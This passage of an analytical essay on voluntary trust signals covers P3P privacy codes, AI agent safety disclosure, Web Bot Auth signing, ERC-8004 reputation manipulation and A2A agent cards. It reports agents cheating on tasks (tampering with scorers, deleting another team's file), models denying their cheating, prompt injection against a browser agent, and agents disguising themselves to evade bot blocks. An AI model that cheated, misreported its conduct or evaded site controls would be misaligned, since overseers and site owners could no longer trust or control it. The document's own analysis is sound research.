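An intrusive site therefore did better by sending nonsense than by telling the truth or staying silent. Cranor, one of P3P's authors, had anticipated this in December 2001, objecting to a proposal for a compact policy that would get past the filter but include an extra code meaning, in effect, "just kidding" (Cranor, 2001). Cranor called it a clear violation of the standard and noted that many people expected the FTC to consider it deceptive.

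In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and checked them for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. The share fell to 24% when they counted by domain, because some companies ran many sites with the same mistake. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies. Amazon's policy consisted of the single invalid code "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 had been "HONK".

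Many errors looked like honest mistakes, such as swapped letters. But thousands of sites had identical strings, and Leon and colleagues traced the most common ones to online advice about getting cookies accepted. `CAO PSA OUR` came from a Microsoft support page, which recommended it for pages that lost cookies when they displayed content in frames. It appeared on 2,756 sites, only 31 of which had the full policy that P3P required. Administrators who copied it may have been trying to repair a broken page rather than deceive anyone, but they were still making privacy claims that they had probably not checked.

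Another string appeared on 4,360 sites. It came from a blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's site, and the post promised that the string "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". The codes were valid, so these sites are not among the 34% with errors. Leon and colleagues looked for privacy policies on 30 of the sites. They found none on half of them, and none of the other 15 policies properly matched the codes. If the string was inaccurate on every site that used it, the share of sites with a faulty or false compact policy would rise to 47%.

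TRUSTe's seal made no visible difference to accuracy. Of 391 certified sites with compact policies, 134 had errors, which is also 34%.

Leon and colleagues found that a large share of adopters had made incomplete, contradictory or false statements, but this does not show adverse selection of the kind Edelman measured. They studied only sites that sent compact policies, so they could not tell whether those sites treated personal data worse than sites that sent none. Their sample was also not random, since most of it came from the stored results of a privacy search engine.

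If Internet Explorer had rejected incomplete and contradictory policies, many sites would have corrected them, as Leon and colleagues expected. But it would still have accepted the string from the O'Reilly post, and more sites might have copied that string instead. Checking the format can improve a sender's statement, but a receiver must also compare the statement with the sender's conduct to reward the practice itself.

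Such a reward can still improve conduct if somebody else punishes false statements. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) states that P3P has no technical means of making sites follow their policies, and it leaves enforcement to laws and industry programmes. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. The FTC appeared to have the power to act against deceptive policies but had not done so by 2010.

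P3P 1.1 never became a full standard because too few software makers supported it. Websites still sent compact policies for years because Internet Explorer blocked some cookies without them. W3C retired the 1.1 specification in August 2018, and W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists the original version as retired too.

### A comparison with chemical companies

The US chemical industry had a similar experience with Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that its main trade association created in 1989. Members assessed their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* studied about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong, as were large and well-known firms, which had more to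 lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members. One analysis suggested that they were slower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* corrected for firms' choice to join and also found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which it approximated by the number of employees. Expelling violators may help. Lenox's *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003) compares four industry programmes and reports that those with a history of expulsions avoided adverse selection, although four are too few to rule out other explanations. King was more positive about Responsible Care after later changes to the programme, reporting in Tuck School of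 Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

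## What deployed AI agents disclose and how they identify themselves

Developers of AI agents mostly decide for themselves what to tell the public about safety, much as websites once decided whether to buy a privacy seal. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025.

The team selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little supervision, be open to the public and handle general tasks without any programming by the user. Each also had to be prominent, for example by attracting at least 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth $1 billion or more. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five operated a browser or a device, and thirteen automated work inside businesses.

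Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public sources such as documentation and published papers, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist. Developers then had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four made substantive comments.

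### What developers publish

| What the Index looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Information in eight safety-related fields | Nothing public for 135 of 240 entries |
| Safety evaluations of the agent itself, among the 13 most autonomous agents | Published for 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | Not disclosed for 25 of 30 agents |
| Testing by third parties | No information for 23 of 30 agents |
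| A default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Not documented for 21 of 30 agents |

Developers were much more open about other subjects. The team found no information for 227 of all 1,350 entries. If both counts define a gap the same way, 56% of the safety entries were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest.

For business platforms, 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Business platforms generally rely on the customer deploying an agent to tell people it is an AI. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one.

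Documents about the underlying models do not fill these gaps. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers report safety tests in system cards. But the developer of a booking agent, for example, decides which tools it can use, what it remembers and when it must ask permission. A model that behaves well in conversation may still be dangerous when it controls a browser and has a payment card number.

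In 2025 security researchers found that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, which is known as prompt injection. Perplexity had published research on reducing this risk, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own evaluations. That count of four may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated system card.

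The Index measures disclosure, not safety. The team ran no experiments on the agents, according to the AI Agent Index website, so an empty entry does not show that a safeguard is missing. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a documented safety framework, for example, but the companies behind the other four may have unpublished frameworks.

Known security problems do not correspond to the level of disclosure either. Incidents or security concerns have been reported for eight agents, including Claude Code, the best documented, and Manus, one of the two least documented. Security researchers probably examine popular products more closely, so an agent with no reported problems may only have received less scrutiny.

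### Whether disclosers behave better

To find out whether developers that disclose more have safer agents, researchers would need to test how the same products behave. The closest evidence is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

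*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

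The developers of the four agents with their own evaluations all have models in the tracker:

| Developer | Agents with their own safety evaluation at the end of 2025 | Cheating rates of some of its models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, Codex | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% each, Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Gemini 4 models 8.0% to 19.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

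OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google had also published an evaluation of an agent, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models tested. Grok 4.7 came next at 50.9%, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Publishing an evaluation therefore did not guarantee a low rate, and three developers are too few to establish a pattern.

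A more basic problem with the comparison is that the tracker tests models, while the Index describes products. HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, runs only on OpenAI models. If it used the same model as ChatGPT Agent, both would have the same score, even though OpenAI published a safety evaluation of its agent and HubSpot did not. The models in the table are also newer than the products in the Index.

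Rankings change with the hazard, too. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its conduct, and a receiver should treat that account like any other self-declaration.

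A direct test would run the 13 most autonomous agents through the same scenarios and compare the four that had published evaluations with the nine that had not. The result might still be inconclusive. If four agents failed, all four would be among the nine about 18% of the time by chance alone. Even a real difference would not prove that disclosure had caused it, because large developers can afford both better safety work and better documentation.

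Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Requiring developers to publish would fill many of the empty entries, but the false privacy codes that websites sent under P3P suggest that somebody would also have to check developers' statements against what their agents do.

### One signed request

A developer's documents are of little use to a website that cannot tell which agent is visiting. Web software sends a User-Agent string, a short text naming the program, but anyone can copy it. Operators can also publish the internet addresses their agents connect from. These are harder to fake, but many customers of a cloud company may share the same addresses, and buying a dedicated block is expensive.

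Seven of the 30 agents published both kinds of identifier. Six others used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from residential or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Web Bot Auth is the system for signing automated HTTP requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the September 2026 version, which is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

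Suppose the trip planner's operator owns planner.example, and its agent wants to read the list of rooms at hotel.example. The agent adds three lines to its request:

| Line | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where the operator publishes its keys, here planner.example |
| Signature-Input | The parts of the request that the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key to use |
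| Signature | The signature itself |

The hotel's server fetches the list of keys from a fixed location on planner.example, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the key identified in the request, checks the signature and confirms that the signature has not expired. In the draft's example, a signature lasts about three hours, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. If the check succeeds, the server can link the request to earlier ones signed under planner.example and apply any limits it has set for that name.

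According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at planner.example signed the covered parts of the request. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request, although people often describe it as proof of the operator's identity. The protocol also does not try to prevent an operator from abandoning one address and starting again under another.

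The signature may cover as little as the name of the site and the address of the keys, in which case anyone who obtained a copy could reuse it for any page on hotel.example until it expired. It covers the body of a request, where a booking form would put the guest's name and card number, only if the agent adds a fingerprint of the body and signs that too.

If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published list, but websites may still accept the key until their stored copies of the list expire. The draft's example list allows sites to keep a copy for a day, and the draft has no faster way to revoke a key.

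A server may also be unable to complete the check, for example because planner.example is offline. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified", rather than "verified" or "invalid", and advise the site to use its existing methods for judging automated visitors. The site should also keep any keys it has already stored. If sites discarded them, an outage at one operator would cancel that operator's keys everywhere at once. A similar risk discouraged browsers from requiring OCSP responses.

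### What an unsigned request reveals

Meunier and Major write that a site receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". Their draft does not require sites to treat unsigned requests differently and gives them no grounds to do so.

This is nearly right while few agents sign their requests, but by the earlier formula it cannot be true at every level of adoption. People's browsers do not sign their requests either, which further complicates matters on the web.

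Suppose a site receives 500 requests from people and 500 from automated programs, and 50 of the automated requests are bad. If no program signs its requests, 5% of unsigned requests are bad. If every good program signs and no bad one does, the unsigned requests are the 500 from people and the 50 bad ones, so 9.1% are bad. A site that loses ten times as much from a bad request as it gains from a good one would only break even by refusing all unsigned requests. So even if every honest agent signed, most sites would not be justified in refusing every unsigned request.

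The result changes if the site can recognise automation in some other way, because every unsigned request from a program in the same example would then be bad. *FP-Agent* (2026) examines one possible method, identifying browsing agents by their technical fingerprints. It describes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth as ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. It also notes that agents can use their language models to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out.

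It is fair to call this "ineffective" if the aim is to catch agents that hide. Meunier and Major aim only to help honest agents that want sites to recognise them. Defenders of email authentication make a similar argument, and both arguments have the same weakness with newcomers.

Unlike MTA-STS and HSTS, the draft also gives operators no way to announce that they always use the protection. If an unsigned request names the trip planner as its sender, the hotel cannot tell from the protocol alone whether the request is forged. It would need to know from another source that the planner signs all its requests.

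### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies are already using Web Bot Auth, though the standard isn't finished. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, which tracks its adoption, lists OpenAI as signing requests from ChatGPT Agent and Amazon as signing by default in AgentCore Browser, a tool that lets customers' agents use the web. CHEQ, a security vendor, reports that Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June 2026. It also says Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, announced in May that it signs requests from its own bots and agents.

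Lumar lists Cloudflare, Akamai and the web host Vercel as companies that check the signatures on incoming requests. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, says it checks each signature before the request reaches a customer's site. The customer then chooses to allow, challenge, delay or block the verified bot. DataDome, which sells bot detection, also checks signatures, including those of agents that use Amazon's AgentCore.

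These examples show which companies support the protocol, but there appears to be no published measurement of how much traffic carries a signature. Lumar described use on the open web as "still niche" in August 2026. Prosopo (2026), another seller of bot protection, advises sites to measure how much of their traffic comes from declared agents, and says few organisations have done so.

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, so signing could apply to a very large amount of traffic. That share includes search crawlers and simple scripts as well as AI agents, and it doesn't show how many agents sign.

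### Easier access, if hiding does not work better

The main reason for an operator to sign its agent's requests is to get into websites more easily. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that sites mostly refuse agents, through a few intermediaries that enforce the rules for many sites. An agent that satisfies one of these companies may therefore gain access to a large part of the web. DataDome says it wants to reduce friction for verified agents, and Shopify uses signatures to decide which agents qualify for higher rate limits.

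These intermediaries could push adoption past its tipping point, as Google and Yahoo did with DMARC records. Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping services and so has an interest in open access, says that Cloudflare added Web Bot Auth to its programme for approved bots on 1 July 2025. The same day, Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers by default and began a trial of charging them. Crawlbase argues that signed traffic is starting to get different access from unsigned traffic.

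But signing also makes an agent easier to block. Suppose sites that account for 70% of an agent's potential business admit signed agents, and the rest refuse all agents they recognise. If the agent instead poses as a person and sites detect it 20% of the time, it reaches 80% of that business. Signing is the better choice only if sites would detect the disguise more than 30% of the time, or if the disguise carries some other penalty. Internet Explorer's cookie filter similarly put honest sites at a disadvantage.

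Legal action could be one such penalty. Amazon threatened it over Comet, which did not identify itself as an agent. Large companies with known products are more exposed to this threat than anonymous operators, so the companies it persuades to identify their agents may be the ones whose agents worry website owners least.

### What signing leaves unproved, and whom it favours

As with SPF, a signature does not prove good intent, but it lets a site link complaints and past behaviour to a name. Prosopo recommends treating the signature as a strong signal but still monitoring the agent's behaviour, partly because keys can leak.

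A signature also doesn't prove that an AI agent sent the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, and proposes a separate check that a model is taking part. Such a check matters for a service that wants to admit AI agents but not scripts. The operator's record is probably more important for a hotel deciding whether to accept a booking.

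Signing should favour small developers, despite a common worry that refusing unsigned agents would favour large firms. A small developer needs only a key and a web address to sign requests, which is why *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* recommends them. Identifying agents by internet address suits companies that own address ranges, but is expensive for everyone else, including people who build agents with open frameworks.

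The worry is more convincing about the companies that decide which signatures to accept. Cloudflare explains on its *Bot Traffic Worldwide* page that it manually approves well-behaved services for its list of verified bots. A new developer could sign every request correctly and still wait for approval, or fail to get it. If a few intermediaries used similar lists and refused everyone else, they would control access to much of the web, however cheap the signatures were. Sites could reduce this control by giving unknown signers limited access at first and raising the limit as those signers build a record.

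Meunier and Major warn that websites could use a key tied to one person to track them, which gives people who run an agent for themselves another reason to hesitate. They suggest using keys that represent a company, role or automated service instead. That is easy for a firm whose agent serves millions of people but harder for someone with a single agent at home.

### Instructions that agents can ignore

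Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself to a site. An older convention, robots.txt, is a text file in which a site tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch, sometimes with different rules for different bots. The file can't verify a visitor's name or enforce its rules, so it works only if bot operators choose to follow it.

Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of six of the 30 agents explicitly state that their crawlers respect robots.txt. For 16 agents, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of accessing the web. These figures describe stated policies and don't measure compliance, and a policy on crawlers may not cover an agent that acts for a user. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

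Perplexity defends ignoring robots.txt when a user requests a page, arguing that its assistant does what a human assistant would do. This argument has some merit because the user could open the same page in a browser, and the convention was designed for crawlers that collect pages in bulk. But a website cannot easily tell whether a visit serves one person's request or is part of bulk collection. Cloudflare also documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identifiers to evade blocks, a practice that is harder to defend with this argument.

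Signatures could make robots.txt easier to apply. Meunier and Major suggest that a site could match a crawler's verified domain against the names in its robots.txt file. An impostor could then no longer use a permitted crawler's name, and the site could trace any violation by a signed crawler to a domain. A crawler that neither signs nor follows the file would be as hard to identify as before.

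## The ERC-8004 agent registry

A signature lets a website link an agent's requests to a name, but that doesn't help if the website has never dealt with that name before. ERC-8004 is a draft standard that is meant to supply the missing history by keeping public records about agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that nobody can secretly alter. Ethereum published the first draft in August 2025, and the system went live on 29 January 2026.

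ERC-8004 is a voluntary trust standard for AI agents. Its Identity Registry lists agents, its Reputation Registry stores feedback about them, and its Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, such as a second party re-running an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, is the fullest measurement so far of such a standard. It covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry in use on any of them.

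### From registration to a first rating

To list the hotel-booking agent, its operator sends a transaction to the Identity Registry, which creates a numbered token and assigns it to the operator's wallet. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other software can reach the agent. The operator can also leave the link blank and add it later.

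The trip planner finds the agent and pays for a booking. To rate the agent, it sends the Reputation Registry the agent's number, a value such as 95 and up to two labels for what the value measures. It can also link to a file with proof of payment. The registry's software checks that the rating does not come from the agent's owner or an authorised operator, but not that the planner ever used the agent. The planner can later revoke the rating but not delete it.

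The next client can get the agent's average rating from the registry, but must first name the reviewers to include. The standard requires this because anyone can distort an average across all reviewers by adding many fake ones.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's standard required the agent to authorise each reviewer and scores to lie between 0 and 100. One participant on Ethereum's standards forum asked for the authorisation rule to be removed, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviews. The criticism was fair, since a dishonest operator could authorise its own fake clients and refuse to authorise real ones who might complain. The version that went live has neither rule.

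### Registered agents and working agents

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Registrations with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Registrations with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The study's abstract describes these services as "live", but the count is based only on what the files list, so the number of working agents may be lower. ASPERN, a firm that analyses agents on blockchains, got an answer from 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted, though it is unclear how many of those were ERC-8004 agents. ASPERN has now counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of which have a readable card.

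Bulk registration explains many of the empty entries on Ethereum, where 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. Some bulk registration is legitimate. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. On BSC, most registrations had valid files but listed no service. The same template description appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. Few of the blank entries are likely to become working agents, because operators who added a link after registering usually did so within a day.

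Empty registrations inflate adoption figures but do little direct harm to receivers. If the trip planner looks up an agent and finds no file, it has about as much information as if the agent had never registered. A false reputation is worse, because the planner may act on it. The two problems overlap on Base, where 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file, so the registry gave clients no service to try before rating them.

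### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a reputation score must meet before a receiver can rely on it, and found that ERC-8004's scores met none of them.

Ratings are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same scale, but ERC-8004 deliberately lets reviewers record any kind of number, from a star rating to a response time. On Base, 730 records gave an agent's revenue, with values as high as several thousand. Even among reviewers who used the same label, "review", some scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

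A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the score at will. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with one rating of:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero, and the registry accepts values from −10^38 to 10^38. The earlier draft's limit of 100 would have prevented this, but an attacker could still submit many high ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent would need only one, because most agents have few ratings.

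Each rating must also reflect a real interaction. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7% of feedback records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some reviewers may have paid without saying so, so the team searched Base for payments of the kind agents commonly use. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made such a payment to anyone.

Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn, which is close to the separation condition in Mittal's model. The median cost of a feedback record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with payments the team could trace, the median had received $0.70. A fake rating on Base would therefore pay for itself if it raised the median agent's income by about 0.4%.

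Xiong and colleagues stress that $0.70 is 259 times the cost of the rating. The ratio overstates the likely profit because one rating would not bring in all of an agent's income, but the income figure is too low for some agents because the team could not trace every payment. The test fails by such a wide margin that neither problem changes the result. The sums are tiny, which limits the harm for now. If agents start to take hotel bookings worth hundreds of dollars, the gain from a fake rating will grow while its cost stays the same.

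*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting payments to unknown agents, adds that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer can lose. The single-use card with a spending limit would limit the trip planner's loss even if every rating were fake.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

The team also looked for signs that people were already exploiting these weaknesses. A Sybil identity is one of many that a single party creates to pose as independent participants. Wallets are free to create, but someone has to send a new wallet some of the blockchain's currency to cover transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues found the wallet that first funded each reviewer, followed the chain of funders back, and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

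| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder is evidence of coordination but not proof. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may receive it from the same wallet. The team excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay out from ordinary wallets. Excluding contracts also means the method can miss campaigns. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. The team found this group by examining its behaviour.

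The study gives no error rate for the flag, but its figures for BSC show how much one mistake could change the results. A single funder there was linked to 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents. If those reviewers were independent, the share of flagged reviewers on BSC would fall from 59% to 33%, and the share of flagged feedback from 96% to about 22%. But at most 312 agents would regain a rating, so at least 71% of rated agents would still have no feedback left, compared with 78% before. The last row of the table is therefore much less sensitive to this kind of error than the other rows.

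Coordinated feedback is not always false praise. Nearly three quarters of the ratings from that BSC group were exactly 70, an odd score to give an agent one wants to promote. An automated testing service with 20 wallets might produce a similar pattern. Among BSC agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback lowered the median agent's score by 9.1 points.

On Ethereum, flagged feedback raised the score by 11 points, and the effect was stronger for agents that looked genuine. Of the rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, 81% had flagged feedback. It raised the median score by 15.9 points among those that also had other feedback. A receiver that ignored empty registrations would therefore be left with the agents whose scores were most inflated.

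Proof of payment did not help to identify honest reviewers. On Base, 92.6% of records with claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence. Reviewers declare this proof themselves, and the registry never checks it.

### Why a good score is not evidence of safety

Xiong and colleagues did not test whether any agent behaved safely, so their study cannot show whether registered or highly rated agents are safer than others. It shows that the scores are poor evidence, but not that the agents are bad. An honest booking agent may have flagged ratings it never asked for, because anyone can rate it. Even genuine ratings would mostly reflect competence, which a dishonest agent may also have.

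If the scores measured something stable about an agent, they should be similar on every blockchain where clients rated it. The team compared 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found almost no correlation between their scores on the two (0.05). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which left little variation to compare. Their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations, but being active does not necessarily make an agent safe.

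An agent can also change while its reputation stays the same. A developer on Ethereum's forum pointed out that an agent's identity does not include the language model it runs on, so an operator could swap the model and keep the old ratings. The identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a bad actor could buy an identity with good ratings instead of starting again with a new one.

### Proposed repairs and later revisions

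Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Empty registrations | Define one test for a live agent, and hide agents that fail it from searches |
| Ratings on different scales | Give each label a fixed unit and range, and define one label for overall quality |
| Averages that one rating can move | Use a median or trimmed average, and limit each reviewer's influence |
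| No evidence of an interaction | Require a link to a settled payment or confirmed task, or at least count unsupported ratings separately |
| Manipulation that costs almost nothing | Make reviewers risk a deposit, or give more weight to those who have paid more |
| Many wallets under one party's control | Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group's influence |

The limits on values and on each reviewer's influence seem easiest to justify. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap would harm few honest clients.

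Requiring a payment would help less than it appears to. An operator could make a real payment to its own agent from a second wallet and get the money back, losing only the fees. If a marketplace took 2%, a $500 payment would cost the operator $10. The requirement would also reduce privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) warns that ERC-8004 already leaves a permanent public record of which clients deal with which agents, and mandatory proof of payment would make that record more complete.

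In the earlier draft, the standard's designers acknowledged that fake reviewers could inflate reputations, and they expected outside services to filter them out. They never presented the raw average as a finished trust score. Xiong and colleagues reply that no general filtering service exists yet. They reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after hearing back, but do not say what the team told them.

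Some outside services have started to appear. RNWY, which publishes trust scores for agents, considers the age of reviewers' wallets because an attacker can't give a new wallet a long history. An attacker could still prepare wallets in advance, and honest newcomers would count for less. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to combine an agent's scores from several blockchains, halves the score of an agent with a single rating and removes the reduction at 1,024 ratings. At the median price on Base, 1,024 fake ratings would cost less than $3, so this rule would deter few attackers unless TAP also filtered out fakes. TAP's lasting penalties for misconduct are more promising, if someone can establish what an agent did.

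The standard was still a draft in July 2026, according to 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company that had deployed only the identity and reputation registries. Proposals since the study have mostly concerned other parts of the system. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes two October drafts that would not change who may leave feedback. One covers how groups of agents make decisions, and the other covers how agents list their skills and identities.

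Work on independent checks has gone further. *erc 8004 contracts*, the documentation for the registry's software, says that this part of the standard is still under revision. 林 (2026) reports in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* that in June the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners submitted ERC-8294, which would let a group of validators check an agent's work instead of a single one. A client could specify how many validators it wanted and how many separate operators they must come from. This would address the Sybil problem directly, but only if somebody can establish that the operators are separate.

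Contributors to Ethereum's forum have also debated what a validation result would mean. One validator might confirm that an agent ran the code it claimed to run, and another might judge whether a proposed trade was wise, but both would report a number from 0 to 100. One contributor who runs a validator of the second kind suggested standard labels to distinguish such results. Without them, the trip planner could mistake a validator's opinion of a booking for proof of how the agent handles card numbers.

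## Agent cards and the treatment of agents that publish nothing

Registry scores are easy to fake, so the trip planner depends heavily on what a booking agent's operator publishes about the agent, which under A2A is the agent card. A complete card can still omit all the safety information the planner needs.

### How one agent finds another

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the planner three ways to find a card. The planner can check a fixed path on the hotel's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, search a registry, or use a card a developer has already configured. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* page notes that the protocol defines no standard interface for registries. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, adds that companies with many agents have to build or buy their own index.

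Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 valid cards, but they probed public domains, so their count leaves out agents that companies connect privately. The A2A protocol also has strong corporate backing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were founding organisations when Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Lumar's *A2A agent card* page lists A2A as on by default in two Microsoft products for building agents. HTTPS spread fastest where hosting companies switched it on for their customers, and agent cards could spread the same way.

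A card has eight required fields and six optional ones.

| Fields | Required? | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, version | Yes | What the operator calls the agent and how it describes it |
| Skills | Yes | What the agent offers to do, in free text |
| Interfaces | Yes | Where to send requests, and in which format |
| Capabilities | Yes | Technical features, such as live progress updates |
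| Default input and output types (two fields) | Yes | Which kinds of data the agent handles |
| Provider | No | The organisation's name and website |
| Security schemes and security requirements | No | How the planner must log in |
| Signatures | No | Data for checking that nobody has altered the card |
| Documentation link, icon | No | Further reading and a picture |

The two security fields describe how the planner must prove its identity to the booking agent and give no information about the booking agent's safety. The card does not have to name the company behind the agent. An operator may also keep a fuller card for clients that log in, so information missing from the public card may appear there.

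Operators can add new kinds of data through "extensions", and one of these could hold safety test results. If the planner asks for an extension that the booking agent lacks, the agent should normally ignore that request and carry on with the task. An operator can mark an extension as required and reject clients that do not support it. But the planner cannot require one of the agent, so it would have to check the agent's card and decline to use the agent if the extension is missing.

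Agents also need to find tools, such as a hotel's room database. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft, uses one term for finding agents and tools, whether before or during a task. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server describes each tool and the inputs it takes, and the model reads that description much as it would a card. The description covers how to call the tool but not whether anyone has tested it.

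### What a signature on a card proves

To sign a card, the operator puts its contents into a standard order and format, then signs the result with a private key. The planner repeats the formatting and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, nobody has changed the card since the holder of the private key signed it.

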